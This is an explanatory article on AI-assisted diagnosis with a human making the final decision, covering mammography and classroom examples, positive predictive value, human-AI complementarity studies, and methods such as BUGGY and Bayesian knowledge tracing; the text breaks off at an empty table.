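# AI-assisted diagnosis in schools and clinics where a human makes the final decision

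## What does it mean for AI to diagnose and a human to decide?

In AI-assisted diagnosis, software helps a professional work out what is wrong with a patient, or what a pupil has failed to understand, and the professional makes the final decision. The software has usually learned from examples, such as scans of past patients whose outcomes doctors know or old answers that teachers have marked.

Suppose a class of twelve-year-olds is adding fractions on tablets. A message on the teacher's screen shows that five pupils are adding the tops and bottoms separately, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5. The teacher can stop the class, take the five aside, or ignore the message because she knows these pupils and thinks they are rushing. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) describes dashboards like this, which summarise patterns of misconception and leave the response to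 the teacher.

A radiologist in a breast-screening unit looks at a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), sees nothing suspicious and marks it as normal. An AI alert then appears, with one small region of the image outlined. She looks again and either changes her reading or keeps it. One product worked roughly this way in Germany, where *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 460,000 women at 12 screening sites.

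### Diagnosis in a classroom and in a clinic

Education researchers use the word "diagnosis" much as doctors do. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Activities and Diagnostic Practices in Medical Education and Teacher Education*, define it for both professions as collecting and combining information about a case to reduce uncertainty before a medical or educational decision. They split the work into four activities: generating hypotheses, generating evidence, evaluating evidence and drawing conclusions. They gave simulated cases to 142 medical students and 122 trainee teachers and coded their written justifications. The medical students devoted a larger share of their justifications to generating hypotheses (16% against 8%), while the trainee teachers devoted a larger share to generating evidence (14% against 7%).

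Software can do any of these activities, and it matters which. The outline on the mammogram directs the radiologist's attention to some of the evidence, while the message about fractions already contains a conclusion.

Pupil diagnosis covers two different jobs. One is to follow what a pupil is thinking during a lesson, which can change from minute to minute. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* distinguishes this from judging fairly stable traits such as attainment, the skill that most research on teachers' diagnosis has measured. The other job is to notice that a child may have a lasting difficulty such as dyslexia. As Niklas, Ufer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhancing diagnostic and intervention-related skills with adaptive feedback*, physicians and school psychologists make the official diagnoses, while teachers spot the signs, respond to them and refer the child if necessary.

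The radiologist's judgement is provisional too. She decides whether a woman should come back for more tests, and those tests determine whether the woman has cancer. In the German study, radiologists recalled about 42 of every 1,000 women, and about 6 of the 1,000 had cancer. The teacher has no biopsy, but she can do a much simpler check by asking the child to explain the sum.

### Who decides

Decision support is software that gives a finding, warning or suggestion to a person who then decides. The final decision is the judgement that people act on. An autonomous system reaches a result, and sometimes acts on it, without waiting for a person.

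Medical software varies in how much of the diagnosis and decision it leaves to the doctor. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains a set of codes that American doctors use to report their services. An appendix to those codes, *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into three classes. Assistive software presents relevant data that a doctor must interpret. Augmentative software produces a score or category, such as a risk index, but no independent interpretation. Autonomous software interprets the case itself, and the AMA divides it into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a doctor must accept or reject. At Level II, the recommended action goes ahead unless a doctor stops it in time. At Level III, the software starts the action automatically and continues until a doctor intervenes.

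"Autonomous" software at Level I still leaves the final decision with a human, and the treatment doesn't go ahead unless a doctor acts. The important change is that at Levels II and III, the treatment goes ahead unless a doctor stops it.

"The human" may also be several people. In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a conference of at least three decides whether to recall the woman. Whatever the arrangement or the law requires, researchers on decision support generally assume that the human remains accountable for the decision, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*.

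### Where the software enters the work

Five arrangements cover most of the tools in use, and one product may combine several.

The software can flag something while the professional is working. *ClassAid* (2026), a system for programming lessons, gives the instructor a card for each student and live alerts about the class, and the instructor can adjust the alert threshold. The equivalent in radiology is concurrent reading. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this term in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks images, for when the marks are available at any time while the clinician interprets the scan.

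A second opinion comes only after the human has formed a view. For example, the software showed the German alert only after a radiologist had read a suspicious-looking examination as normal. Because the radiologist's reading came before the advice, researchers could count how often the advice changed the reading.

The software's answer can also come first, as when a dermatologist opens a photograph of a mole that already carries a label. This is quick, but once the dermatologist has seen the label, nobody can find out what they would have thought without it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), by contrast, starts its formal analysis from a setting in which the human and the machine each answer without access to the other's answer.

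Sorting by risk changes the order in which people look at cases, or how carefully they look. A hospital can move suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue, and a school can rank pupils by their risk of failing. The German product also tagged the least suspicious mammograms, 59% of those in the AI group, as "normal". Radiologists still read them, but spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on examinations with no tag. Presumably they read some of the tagged images faster because those images were easier, but the tag itself may also have sped them up.

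Finally, the software can draft something for a human to approve. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, expects AI to write complete imaging reports for supervising physicians to review, and cites a heart ultrasound model trained on more than twelve million videos. In schools, *LearnLens* (2025) summarises pupils' open-ended answers and suggests what to teach next. Teachers trusted its summaries but were sceptical of suggestions that went beyond the pupils' answers, such as changes to lesson plans. This distinction seems sensible, since a teacher can check a summary against the answers.

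### What a flag is worth

Three numbers measure how well a test or software program separates people who have a condition from those who don't. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is what a teacher with a list of flagged pupils needs to know.

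In an invented example, 70 of 1,000 pupils have dyslexia, and the screening test's sensitivity and specificity are both 85%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has dyslexia | about 60 | about 10 | 70 |
| Does not have dyslexia | about 140 | about 790 | 930 |
| Total | about 200 | about 800 | 1,000 |

The test correctly flags about 60 of the 70 pupils with dyslexia (85%) and wrongly flags about 140 of the other 930 (15%). Only 60 of the 200 flagged pupils therefore have dyslexia, a positive predictive value of about 30%. A teacher who reads "85% accurate" as "this child is 85% likely to have dyslexia" greatly overestimates the chance. A negative result is much more reliable, since about 790 of the 800 unflagged pupils don't have dyslexia, but the other 10 do and need help.

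The share of flags that are correct depends largely on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested. If the same test is given to 1,000 children, half of whom have dyslexia, 85% of its flags will be right. For a breast cancer test with the same sensitivity and specificity, at the German rate of about 6 cases per 1,000 women, only about 3% will be. Radiologists do better: of the 19,330 women recalled in the German study, 2,881 (15%) had cancer.

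Sensitivity and specificity also depend on a threshold that somebody chooses. Much of this software produces a score and flags cases that score above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so either figure means little when a vendor quotes it without the other.

### Better than the person, or better than both

Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person without it. Complementarity means that the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone, which can happen only when each makes mistakes that the other's input helps correct. Some papers, including *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), call complementarity "synergy".

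If a school psychologist judges 70 of 100 cases correctly alone and 80 with the help of software, the improvement is augmentation. If the software alone would have got 60 right, the result is also complementarity, because the two together do better than either alone. If the software alone would have got 85 right, the psychologist is losing five correct answers by overruling or misreading it. A trial that compares only the psychologist with and without the software can show augmentation but not complementarity, because its results would be 70 and 80 in both cases.

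Most trials compare people using AI with people working without it. The FDA recommends the unaided reader as the usual comparison for software that marks images, which is reasonable because the regulator wants to know whether the device improves the reader's performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from experiments in which people worked with generative AI, but only 171 included a score for the AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but in that smaller set they did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

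*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, points out that no meaningful AI-alone baseline exists when the outcome is human learning. A trial of whether pupils learn more when their teacher has a dashboard can therefore show at most augmentation, meaning that pupils learn more than they would from the teacher alone. Diagnosis can have an AI-alone baseline, because researchers can score the software's and the teacher's diagnoses of the same pupils.

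Complementarity is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Ferrario and colleagues observe that a poor clinician and a poor model can achieve it by performing slightly less badly together than either does alone. It does not account for the time needed to achieve the gain, and nobody can measure it until the right answers are known, which is too late to guide the decision being made.

### From an accurate model to a better outcome

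An accurate model helps a pupil or patient only if its output improves the professional's decision, the decision changes what somebody does, and that action helps the pupil learn or the patient get better. According to *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, agencies that assess medical tests already agree that accuracy is not enough by itself, and that results must change how doctors manage patients in ways that improve health.

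A process measure records what the professional did, such as writing down a correct diagnosis. An outcome is what happened to the pupil or patient. Evidence is scarcer for outcomes than for process measures. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) examined 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe by March 2023. Two thirds had at least one peer-reviewed paper, but only 31% had any evidence about the software's effect on radiologists' judgements, treatment, patients or costs, rather than just its own performance.

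Software that did well on past cases can do worse on new ones that differ, so its advantage can disappear before a professional sees its results. Google's mammography system was more sensitive than the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from British screening services (54% against 44%). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough that its threshold needed resetting.

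The next loss occurs between the advice and the decision. A professional may accept wrong advice, which is over-reliance, or reject correct advice, which is under-reliance. The tendency to over-rely is called automation bias. In the German study, the alert appeared for 2,233 examinations and radiologists accepted it for 1,077. Of those 1,077, 541 led to a recall and 204 to a diagnosis of cancer. Radiologists rejected more than half the alerts. Many of those rejections were surely correct, since most of the accepted alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, but the counts alone are not enough to tell how many were wrong.

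The decision then has to change what happens. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on 93,326 chest X-rays in England, in which AI moved abnormal images up the reporting queue on some days and not on others. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan, the more detailed scan that usually comes next, was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to report at once and arrange the next tests.

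A flag may also prompt no action. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a trial in which software searched health records for signs of dementia. Used alone, the software did not increase diagnostic assessments or new diagnoses.

A correct diagnosis may not help, even when it leads to the right action. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* points out that a test that is 99% accurate may do nothing for patients who have no effective treatment. Similarly, the teacher may believe a correct message about the five pupils and sit down with them, but if she repeats the explanation of fractions that failed the first time, they will probably go on adding the denominators.

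## When can a person and an AI together be right more often than either alone?

A teacher may think her pupils are making mistakes because they are rushing, while the software's diagnosis is that they are adding the denominators. She has to decide which diagnosis to act on. If she adopts the software's diagnosis whenever it is right and keeps her own whenever the software is wrong, she will do better than she or the software could alone. Nobody chooses correctly every time, but in October 2026 Campagner and colleagues worked out how often a person must do so for the pair to achieve complementarity, meaning that together they are right more often than either alone. Anyone with the right records can check this condition by counting.

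Each case has three answers: the person's first view, the AI's answer and the final decision. Each is scored as right (1) or wrong (0), so there are eight possible patterns. The table below counts these patterns in two experiments that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. In the other, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in video clips of the large bowel. In both, participants answered without help, saw the AI's answer, then made a final decision.

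| First view, AI, final decision | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, and the person stays with the answer | 947 | 6,464 |
| 000 | Both wrong, and the final decision is wrong too | 82 | 1,126 |
| 101 | The person rightly overrules the AI | 202 | 954 |
| 010 | The person wrongly overrules the AI (under-reliance) | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The person rightly adopts the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
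| 100 | The person wrongly adopts the AI's answer (over-reliance) | 21 | 540 |
| 110 | Both right, but the person switches to a wrong answer | 11 | 173 |
| 001 | Both wrong, but the person switches to the right answer | 1 | 245 |
| Total | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

### The two conditions

Suppose the person never abandons an answer that they and the AI agree on. The final decision then differs from the AI's answer only when the person overrules it. The pair is therefore right more often than the AI alone exactly when the person corrects the AI's wrong answers more often than they overrule its right ones.

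The comparison with the unaided person works in the same way. The final decision differs from the first view only where the person adopts the AI's answer, so the pair beats the person exactly when right adoptions outnumber wrong ones. Complementarity requires both. Campagner and colleagues call the two conditions Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction, and their main theorem is that, for a person who never abandons a shared answer, the pair achieves complementarity if and only if both conditions hold. In symbols, with P for the share of cases:

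P(final decision right) − P(AI right) = P(101) − P(010)

P(final decision right) − P(first view right) = P(011) − P(100)

People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI both gave. Adding P(001) − P(110) to the right-hand side of each line accounts for this, and complementarity then means that both totals are above zero.

The theorem is close to bookkeeping, so it holds for any task and any kind of AI, but it doesn't show how to overrule well. It does explain why a better AI can fail to make the person and AI together more accurate. If the software improves and the doctor keeps overruling it as often as before, and no more selectively, some overrulings that used to be right become wrong.

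### Two experiments, counted

In the knee study, the radiologists' first judgments were right in 76% of readings, the AI was right in 80%, and the final decisions were right in 77%. The AI helped the radiologists slightly, which counts as augmentation, but the AI alone would have given the hospital more correct readings.

Most of the loss came from radiologists overruling the AI. They disagreed with it 507 times and kept their own view in 440 of those cases. They were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, which put them 36 readings behind the AI. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 46 times out of 67. They therefore settled 248 of the 507 disagreements correctly, or 49%, about what chance would give. Siding with the AI every time would have settled 284 correctly. The radiologists lost another ten readings, net, by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed.

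Before the final decision, the radiologist, the AI or both had given the correct answer in 1,465 of the 1,548 readings (95%). The final decision was still wrong in 270 of those 1,465 readings.

The endoscopists' first view was right in 77% of cases, the AI's answer in 73% and the final decision in 80%. The endoscopists overruled the AI 1,205 times and were right 954 times. They adopted its answer 1,367 times and were right 827 times.

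This is partly because the endoscopists were more accurate than their AI, and so more likely to be right when they disagreed with it. But they also chose well when to keep their own view, which was right in 58% of all disagreements and in 79% of those where they stuck to it. For the knee radiologists, the figures were 44% and 46%, so whether they stuck to their view was almost unrelated to whether it was right. The endoscopists also had a right answer available less often, since at least one of the two, endoscopist or AI, was right in only 87% of their cases.

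### Three successes in seven

Campagner and colleagues made the same count for five more experiments. Percentages in the table are the share of correct answers.

| Task | First view | AI | Final decision | Overrulings right / wrong | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | Simulated |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | Simulated |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | Simulated |
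| Inflammation, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | Simulated |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | Simulated |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | Real |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | Real |

In the last three of the seven, clinicians and the AI together were right more often than either alone. In all three, the clinicians' first view was at least as accurate as the AI's, while in the other four the AI was more accurate. In all seven, clinicians who switched to the AI's answer were right to do so more often than they were wrong, so the four failures happened because clinicians overruled the AI when it was right.

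In each of the four failures, clinicians overruled the AI in at least two thirds of disagreements, mostly when they shouldn't have. This doesn't fit well with the authors' description of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from stepping in. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI is right in most disagreements, so a person who isn't very selective about overruling it will usually be wrong to do so. A later section covers the psychology of why people hold on to wrong first views.

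A team of a person and an AI can outperform both of its members even if the person often rejects correct advice, provided that the person catches enough of the AI's mistakes. In the ulcerative colitis experiment, clinicians whose first view was wrong rejected correct advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times, which is heavy under-reliance. The clinicians and the AI together were still right more often than either alone, because the clinicians also rejected wrong advice 494 times and accepted it only 141 times.

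The evidence is limited to seven experiments, six of which come from earlier papers by members of the same research group. The largest gain, nine percentage points on spinal X-rays, rests on only 288 decisions. Five experiments used a simulated AI, meaning prepared advice presented as a system's output, and only one of those showed complementarity, whereas both experiments with real software did. Perhaps real software fails in ways that clinicians can recognise, for instance on blurred images, and prepared errors offer no such clue, but two experiments are too few to establish this.

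### Broken legs

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the ideal case for overruling a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does most weeks, but a psychologist knows that the man has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't take broken legs into account, so the psychologist should ignore its prediction.

Teachers often know things about a student that diagnostic software doesn't. The software may attribute a boy's run of wrong answers to a misconception about fractions, when his teacher knows that he has a new baby sister and hasn't slept. Having a relevant fact that the software never received is one of the best reasons to overrule it.

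People see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. Campagner and colleagues explain their first condition as requiring the person to identify real exceptions more often than they invent them. Meehl himself thought the research strongly favoured statistical prediction over clinicians' judgement, and a later assessment of his work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), concluded that this view had "stood up extremely well". The knee radiologists are a modern example of the problem, having identified 202 real exceptions and imagined 238.

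### Why accuracy and confidence are not enough

Knowing about a broken leg helps a person correct the formula only because the two err on different cases. Suppose a teacher and a program each diagnose 80 of 100 pupils correctly. If they are wrong about the same 20 pupils, choosing between their answers can't get more than 80 right. If they are wrong about different pupils, someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would get all 100 right. If their errors are unrelated, that person would get about 96. The teacher and the program are each 80% accurate in all three cases, so a school can't tell from their accuracy alone whether combining them could help.

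In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) proved that under certain conditions a person and an AI together cannot be right more often than either alone, and constructed examples in which they can. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, summarise the finding as showing that this improvement is possible exactly when the person does better on some of the cases and the AI does better on others.

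That leaves the problem of knowing which part a given case belongs to. Peng and colleagues proved that following whichever party says it is surer isn't reliable, even when both are calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that of all the patients to whom a doctor gives an 80% chance of disease, 80% have it. The theorem assumes calibrated parties and yes-or-no questions, and it covers every fixed rule that turns the stated probabilities into a verdict, including averaging them and taking a majority vote. Any such rule either defers to the same party essentially always or, in some situations, does worse than the less accurate of the two.

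An invented example with 100 patients shows how this can happen.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Number who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives an 80% chance of illness to 50 patients, of whom 40 are ill, and a 40% chance to another 50, of whom 20 are ill. If each calls a patient ill at anything above 50%, each diagnoses 70 of the 100 correctly. Following whoever is surer gets only 60 right, because in the last two rows, where the two disagree, the surer one calls all 20 patients ill and none of them is ill. Averaging the two estimates gives 60% for those patients, which leads to the same 20 mistakes.

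The doctor's 80% is a fair estimate across all the patients who receive it, but a very poor one for the patients on whom the AI disagrees. A disagreement changes how reliable each party's confidence is, and neither can tell by how much from their own record. They would need a joint record of both answers and the correct diagnosis for many past cases. Someone with that record could see that the less confident party is always right in these disagreements, and by following that party the pair would get 80 right.

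The theorem allows one exception. A calibrated party that is completely certain is right whatever the other thinks, so one safe arrangement is to let one party decide and the other step in only for obvious mistakes. The exception is narrow because 95% confidence isn't enough, and a real clinician who feels certain may still be wrong.

None of this rules out a skilled human decision-maker, since a clinician who has examined the patient isn't applying a fixed rule to two numbers. Campagner and colleagues stress this point, and let the final decision depend on anything in the situation. The clinician's knowledge of the case then has to take the place of the joint record in the example. But people seem to find it hard to judge how their own evidence relates to the machine's. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists gave AI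 predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate.

### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A g of 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

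On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (g = −0.23). If accuracy were all that mattered, it would have been better on average to let the stronger of the two work alone.

The average combines two opposite patterns. The pair did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). The same experimental design produced both. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

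A human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That seems plausible for the reviews, because someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding whether the AI has made a mistake. If their errors are unrelated, a person who is right 55% of the time will be right in only about 31% of their disagreements with an AI that is right 73% of the time.

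These figures are limited because most of the experiments predate today's leading models and many used simple classifiers, as Margondai and colleagues point out. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular clinic or school.

Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2026 update on generative AI, which covers 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Still, the update and the older review agree, even though they cover different kinds of AI and almost entirely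 different papers. In the update, pairs that divided the task between them did better, though other features of those experiments might explain this. A later section covers ways of sharing the work.

Reviews confined to medicine provide less evidence on complementarity. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies and found that clinicians' sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% with AI and their specificity from 82% to 87%, although the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. These figures measure only augmentation, the improvement over clinicians working alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten peer-reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy, and the result was compatible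 with anything from a drastic loss to a thirtyfold gain. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

If AI keeps improving faster than the people who use it, there will be more tasks where a person overruling the AI reduces accuracy. The improvement that AI gives people over working unaided could also keep growing. In the 2026 update, that improvement was larger where the AI performed better than the person.

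### Pooling answers by rule

The evidence so far concerns people who see the AI's answer and then choose. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) removed that step in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 vignettes from an online platform where doctors practise on written cases, along with 40,762 physician responses. They gave the same vignettes to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank its five most probable diagnoses.

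A program then combined the lists. It first translated every diagnosis into a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis scored 1 for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The program multiplied each score by a weight based on the source's accuracy on a separate set of vignettes, then added up the weighted scores for each diagnosis. The diagnosis with the highest total came first on the joint list.

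Adding one physician improved all five models, even though four of them were more accurate than the average physician. Mixed groups of physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models.

As the theory would suggest, doctors and models together did better because they tended to make different mistakes. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and in 30% to 38% of those cases an individual physician had named it, usually in first place. The models' answers were more like each other's than like the doctors', especially when the models were wrong. The open-ended question also helped. On a yes-or-no question, two parties who are both wrong necessarily give the same answer. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, they will usually give different wrong answers, so agreement between a doctor and a model is good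 evidence that they are right.

So complementarity is achievable in diagnosis, with ordinary doctors and models that are now old. But no physician in the study saw a model's answer or made the final decision, because the rule determined the result. Zöller and colleagues propose that future experiments give the joint list to the responsible physician as a recommendation. The findings of the knee study would then be relevant again, because the physician may overrule a good list for a bad reason. They also think their gains are an upper limit for practice, because the platform's editors favoured instructive cases over the common, straightforward ones that doctors mostly see.

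### Conversation instead of advice

Another way around the problem is to let the person talk with the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants answered alone, and then in conversation with one of two language models. Alone, the participants were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and a small Llama model 39%. People gained about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, and in both cases the person and model together were right more often than either alone.

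People improved even on questions the model could not solve alone, and copying its answers can't explain that improvement. Perhaps they asked for a definition, or tried out an argument and noticed where it failed. Some of the gain may also come from better questioning, since a person who asks a model three times in different ways may get a better answer than it gave in the single attempt used to score it alone.

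Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received one-way advice with an explanation. On average, these pairs also did better than either the person or the AI alone. But nearly all the gain came from accepting the AI's answer when it was right, and on every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The pairs captured between 21% and 38% of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the AI's. This kind of result depends heavily on how often the AI errs on the questions chosen, and in the logical reasoning task, the pairs' advantage over the better of the person and the AI did not hold up once the analysis accounted for that.

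In this study, being good at a task and being good at it with AI were partly separate skills. In the group with the best measurements, at least 38% of the variation in how well people worked with the AI was unrelated to how well they worked alone. People who were better at working out what information the model had did better when using it, but no better alone. If the same holds for clinicians, a hospital can't assume that its best diagnostician is also the best person to pair with the software. However, the study didn't test diagnosis. A multiple-choice physics question contains everything needed to answer it, but a patient's first account of their symptoms seldom contains everything needed for a diagnosis.

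### What a past success is evidence for

Suppose a hospital finds that its endoscopists and their software are right more often together than either is alone. Ferrario and colleagues would treat this result, called complementarity, as evidence for the next patient that the hospital's way of working is reliable. They argue that researchers have misplaced its importance by treating it as the standard that a pair must meet.

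Their argument draws on reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A patient can't check a diagnosis, and the doctor can't until the tests come back, but both can ask what kind of process produced it. If a certain kind of clinician using certain software in a certain way has repeatedly done better on this task than the clinician or the software alone, that record gives the patient some reason to accept the result. Other reasons are that the team follows accepted professional standards, its members have suitable training, and somebody monitors the results.

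This view fits the evidence better than a simple pass or fail. The three successes and four failures in the clinical experiments each involved a particular group of clinicians using particular software, so on this view we shouldn't expect the results to carry over to other groups. A software update changes the process, and a few months of practice may too, as users learn where the AI goes wrong or stop checking for its mistakes. The earlier record is then weaker evidence until new cases are added.

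The argument also changes what a hospital or school should record. Campagner and colleagues recommend monitoring how often people and AI disagree and how often each corrects the other. This requires recording the person's view before the AI's answer appears. Ferrario and colleagues would also record how much time and effort the gain took, and check whether it holds for different groups of people. A school could find that its teachers and software together do better than either alone across a year group, but worse than the teachers alone for pupils who are still learning the language of the lesson.

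## How does software diagnose a pupil during a lesson?

Software infers what a pupil understands from what the pupil types, clicks or says. In the fractions lesson, it might compare pupils' wrong answers with a list of known faulty methods. It might also use each pupil's sequence of right and wrong answers to estimate whether they have mastered the skill, or pass their written explanations to a language model. These three approaches give the teacher different information and fail in different ways.

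### Matching answers to faulty methods

A pupil who writes 52 − 37 = 25 is probably following a faulty method, such as subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column (7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2). In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built a program called BUGGY to find errors like this. *Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning* (Collins, 1978) describes how BUGGY splits addition and subtraction into small steps and represents each faulty method, or "bug", as the correct procedure with something changed. The program can then work through a test with that bug to show whether it produces the pupil's answers.

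One matching answer is weak evidence that a pupil has a particular bug, because different bugs can produce the same answer. On 52 − 37, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 25. A pupil who borrows a ten for the units column but forgets to take it off the tens also gets 25, because 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. The two bugs give different answers on 52 − 38, where the first pupil gets 26 and the second gets 24. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) therefore accept that a pupil has a bug only if it accounts for every answer on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones.

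Brown and Burton ran BUGGY on a subtraction test that 1,300 pupils in grades four to six had taken. About 40% of the pupils used essentially correct methods, about 40% made systematic errors and about 20% made errors that looked random to the program. These were the three most common bugs:

| Faulty method | Example | Pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a 0 to 9 when borrowing, but doesn't go on to borrow from the next column | 103 − 45 = 158 | 107 |
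| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 253 − 118 = 145 | 54 |
| Skips a 0 when borrowing, and writes the bottom digit wherever the top digit is 0 | 204 − 25 = 129 | 34 |

Collins writes that such errors are likely to look random to a teacher. The total mark is little help, because one bug in a basic step can cause more wrong answers than several bugs in more advanced steps.

Brown and VanLehn's explanation of where bugs come from also shows why matching often fails. A pupil who has missed or forgotten part of a method may get stuck when she has to borrow from a zero, for instance. She then improvises, and may do so differently next time. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, a summary of the theory, quotes VanLehn's later observation that pupils "shift back and forth among bugs" while the gap underneath stays the same. If a pupil shifts halfway through a test, her answers won't fit any single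 bug. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, reported that subtraction programs of this kind couldn't diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

Someone also has to write a list of bugs for each new topic, which is a lot of work. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that avoids this work by inferring from a pupil's answers how the pupil has wrongly combined basic skills.

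### Estimating whether a pupil has mastered a skill

Bayesian knowledge tracing ignores why an answer is wrong. It estimates the probability that a pupil has mastered a skill and updates the estimate after every answer. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, set out the method, which needs four numbers for each skill:

- L, the current estimate that the pupil has mastered it
- G, the chance that a pupil who hasn't mastered it answers correctly anyway (a guess)
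- S, the chance that a pupil who has mastered it answers wrongly (a slip)
- T, the chance that a pupil who hasn't mastered it learns it at this step

The software first works out M, the probability that the pupil had mastered the skill when she answered:

After a right answer: M = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: M = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for learning:

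New L = M + (1 − M)T

Suppose L is 0.40, G is 0.20, and S and T are both 0.10. Out of 100 such pupils, 40 have mastered the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly. Of the 60 who haven't, 12 guess correctly. So 36 of the 48 right answers come from pupils with the skill, and M is 0.75. Adding a tenth of the remaining 0.25 for learning gives a new estimate of 0.775.

Wrong answers come from 4 pupils who slipped and 48 who lack the skill, so M is 4/52, or about 0.08. Learning raises that to about 0.17. Carrying on with the same numbers gives:

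| Answers so far | Estimate of mastery |
|---|---|
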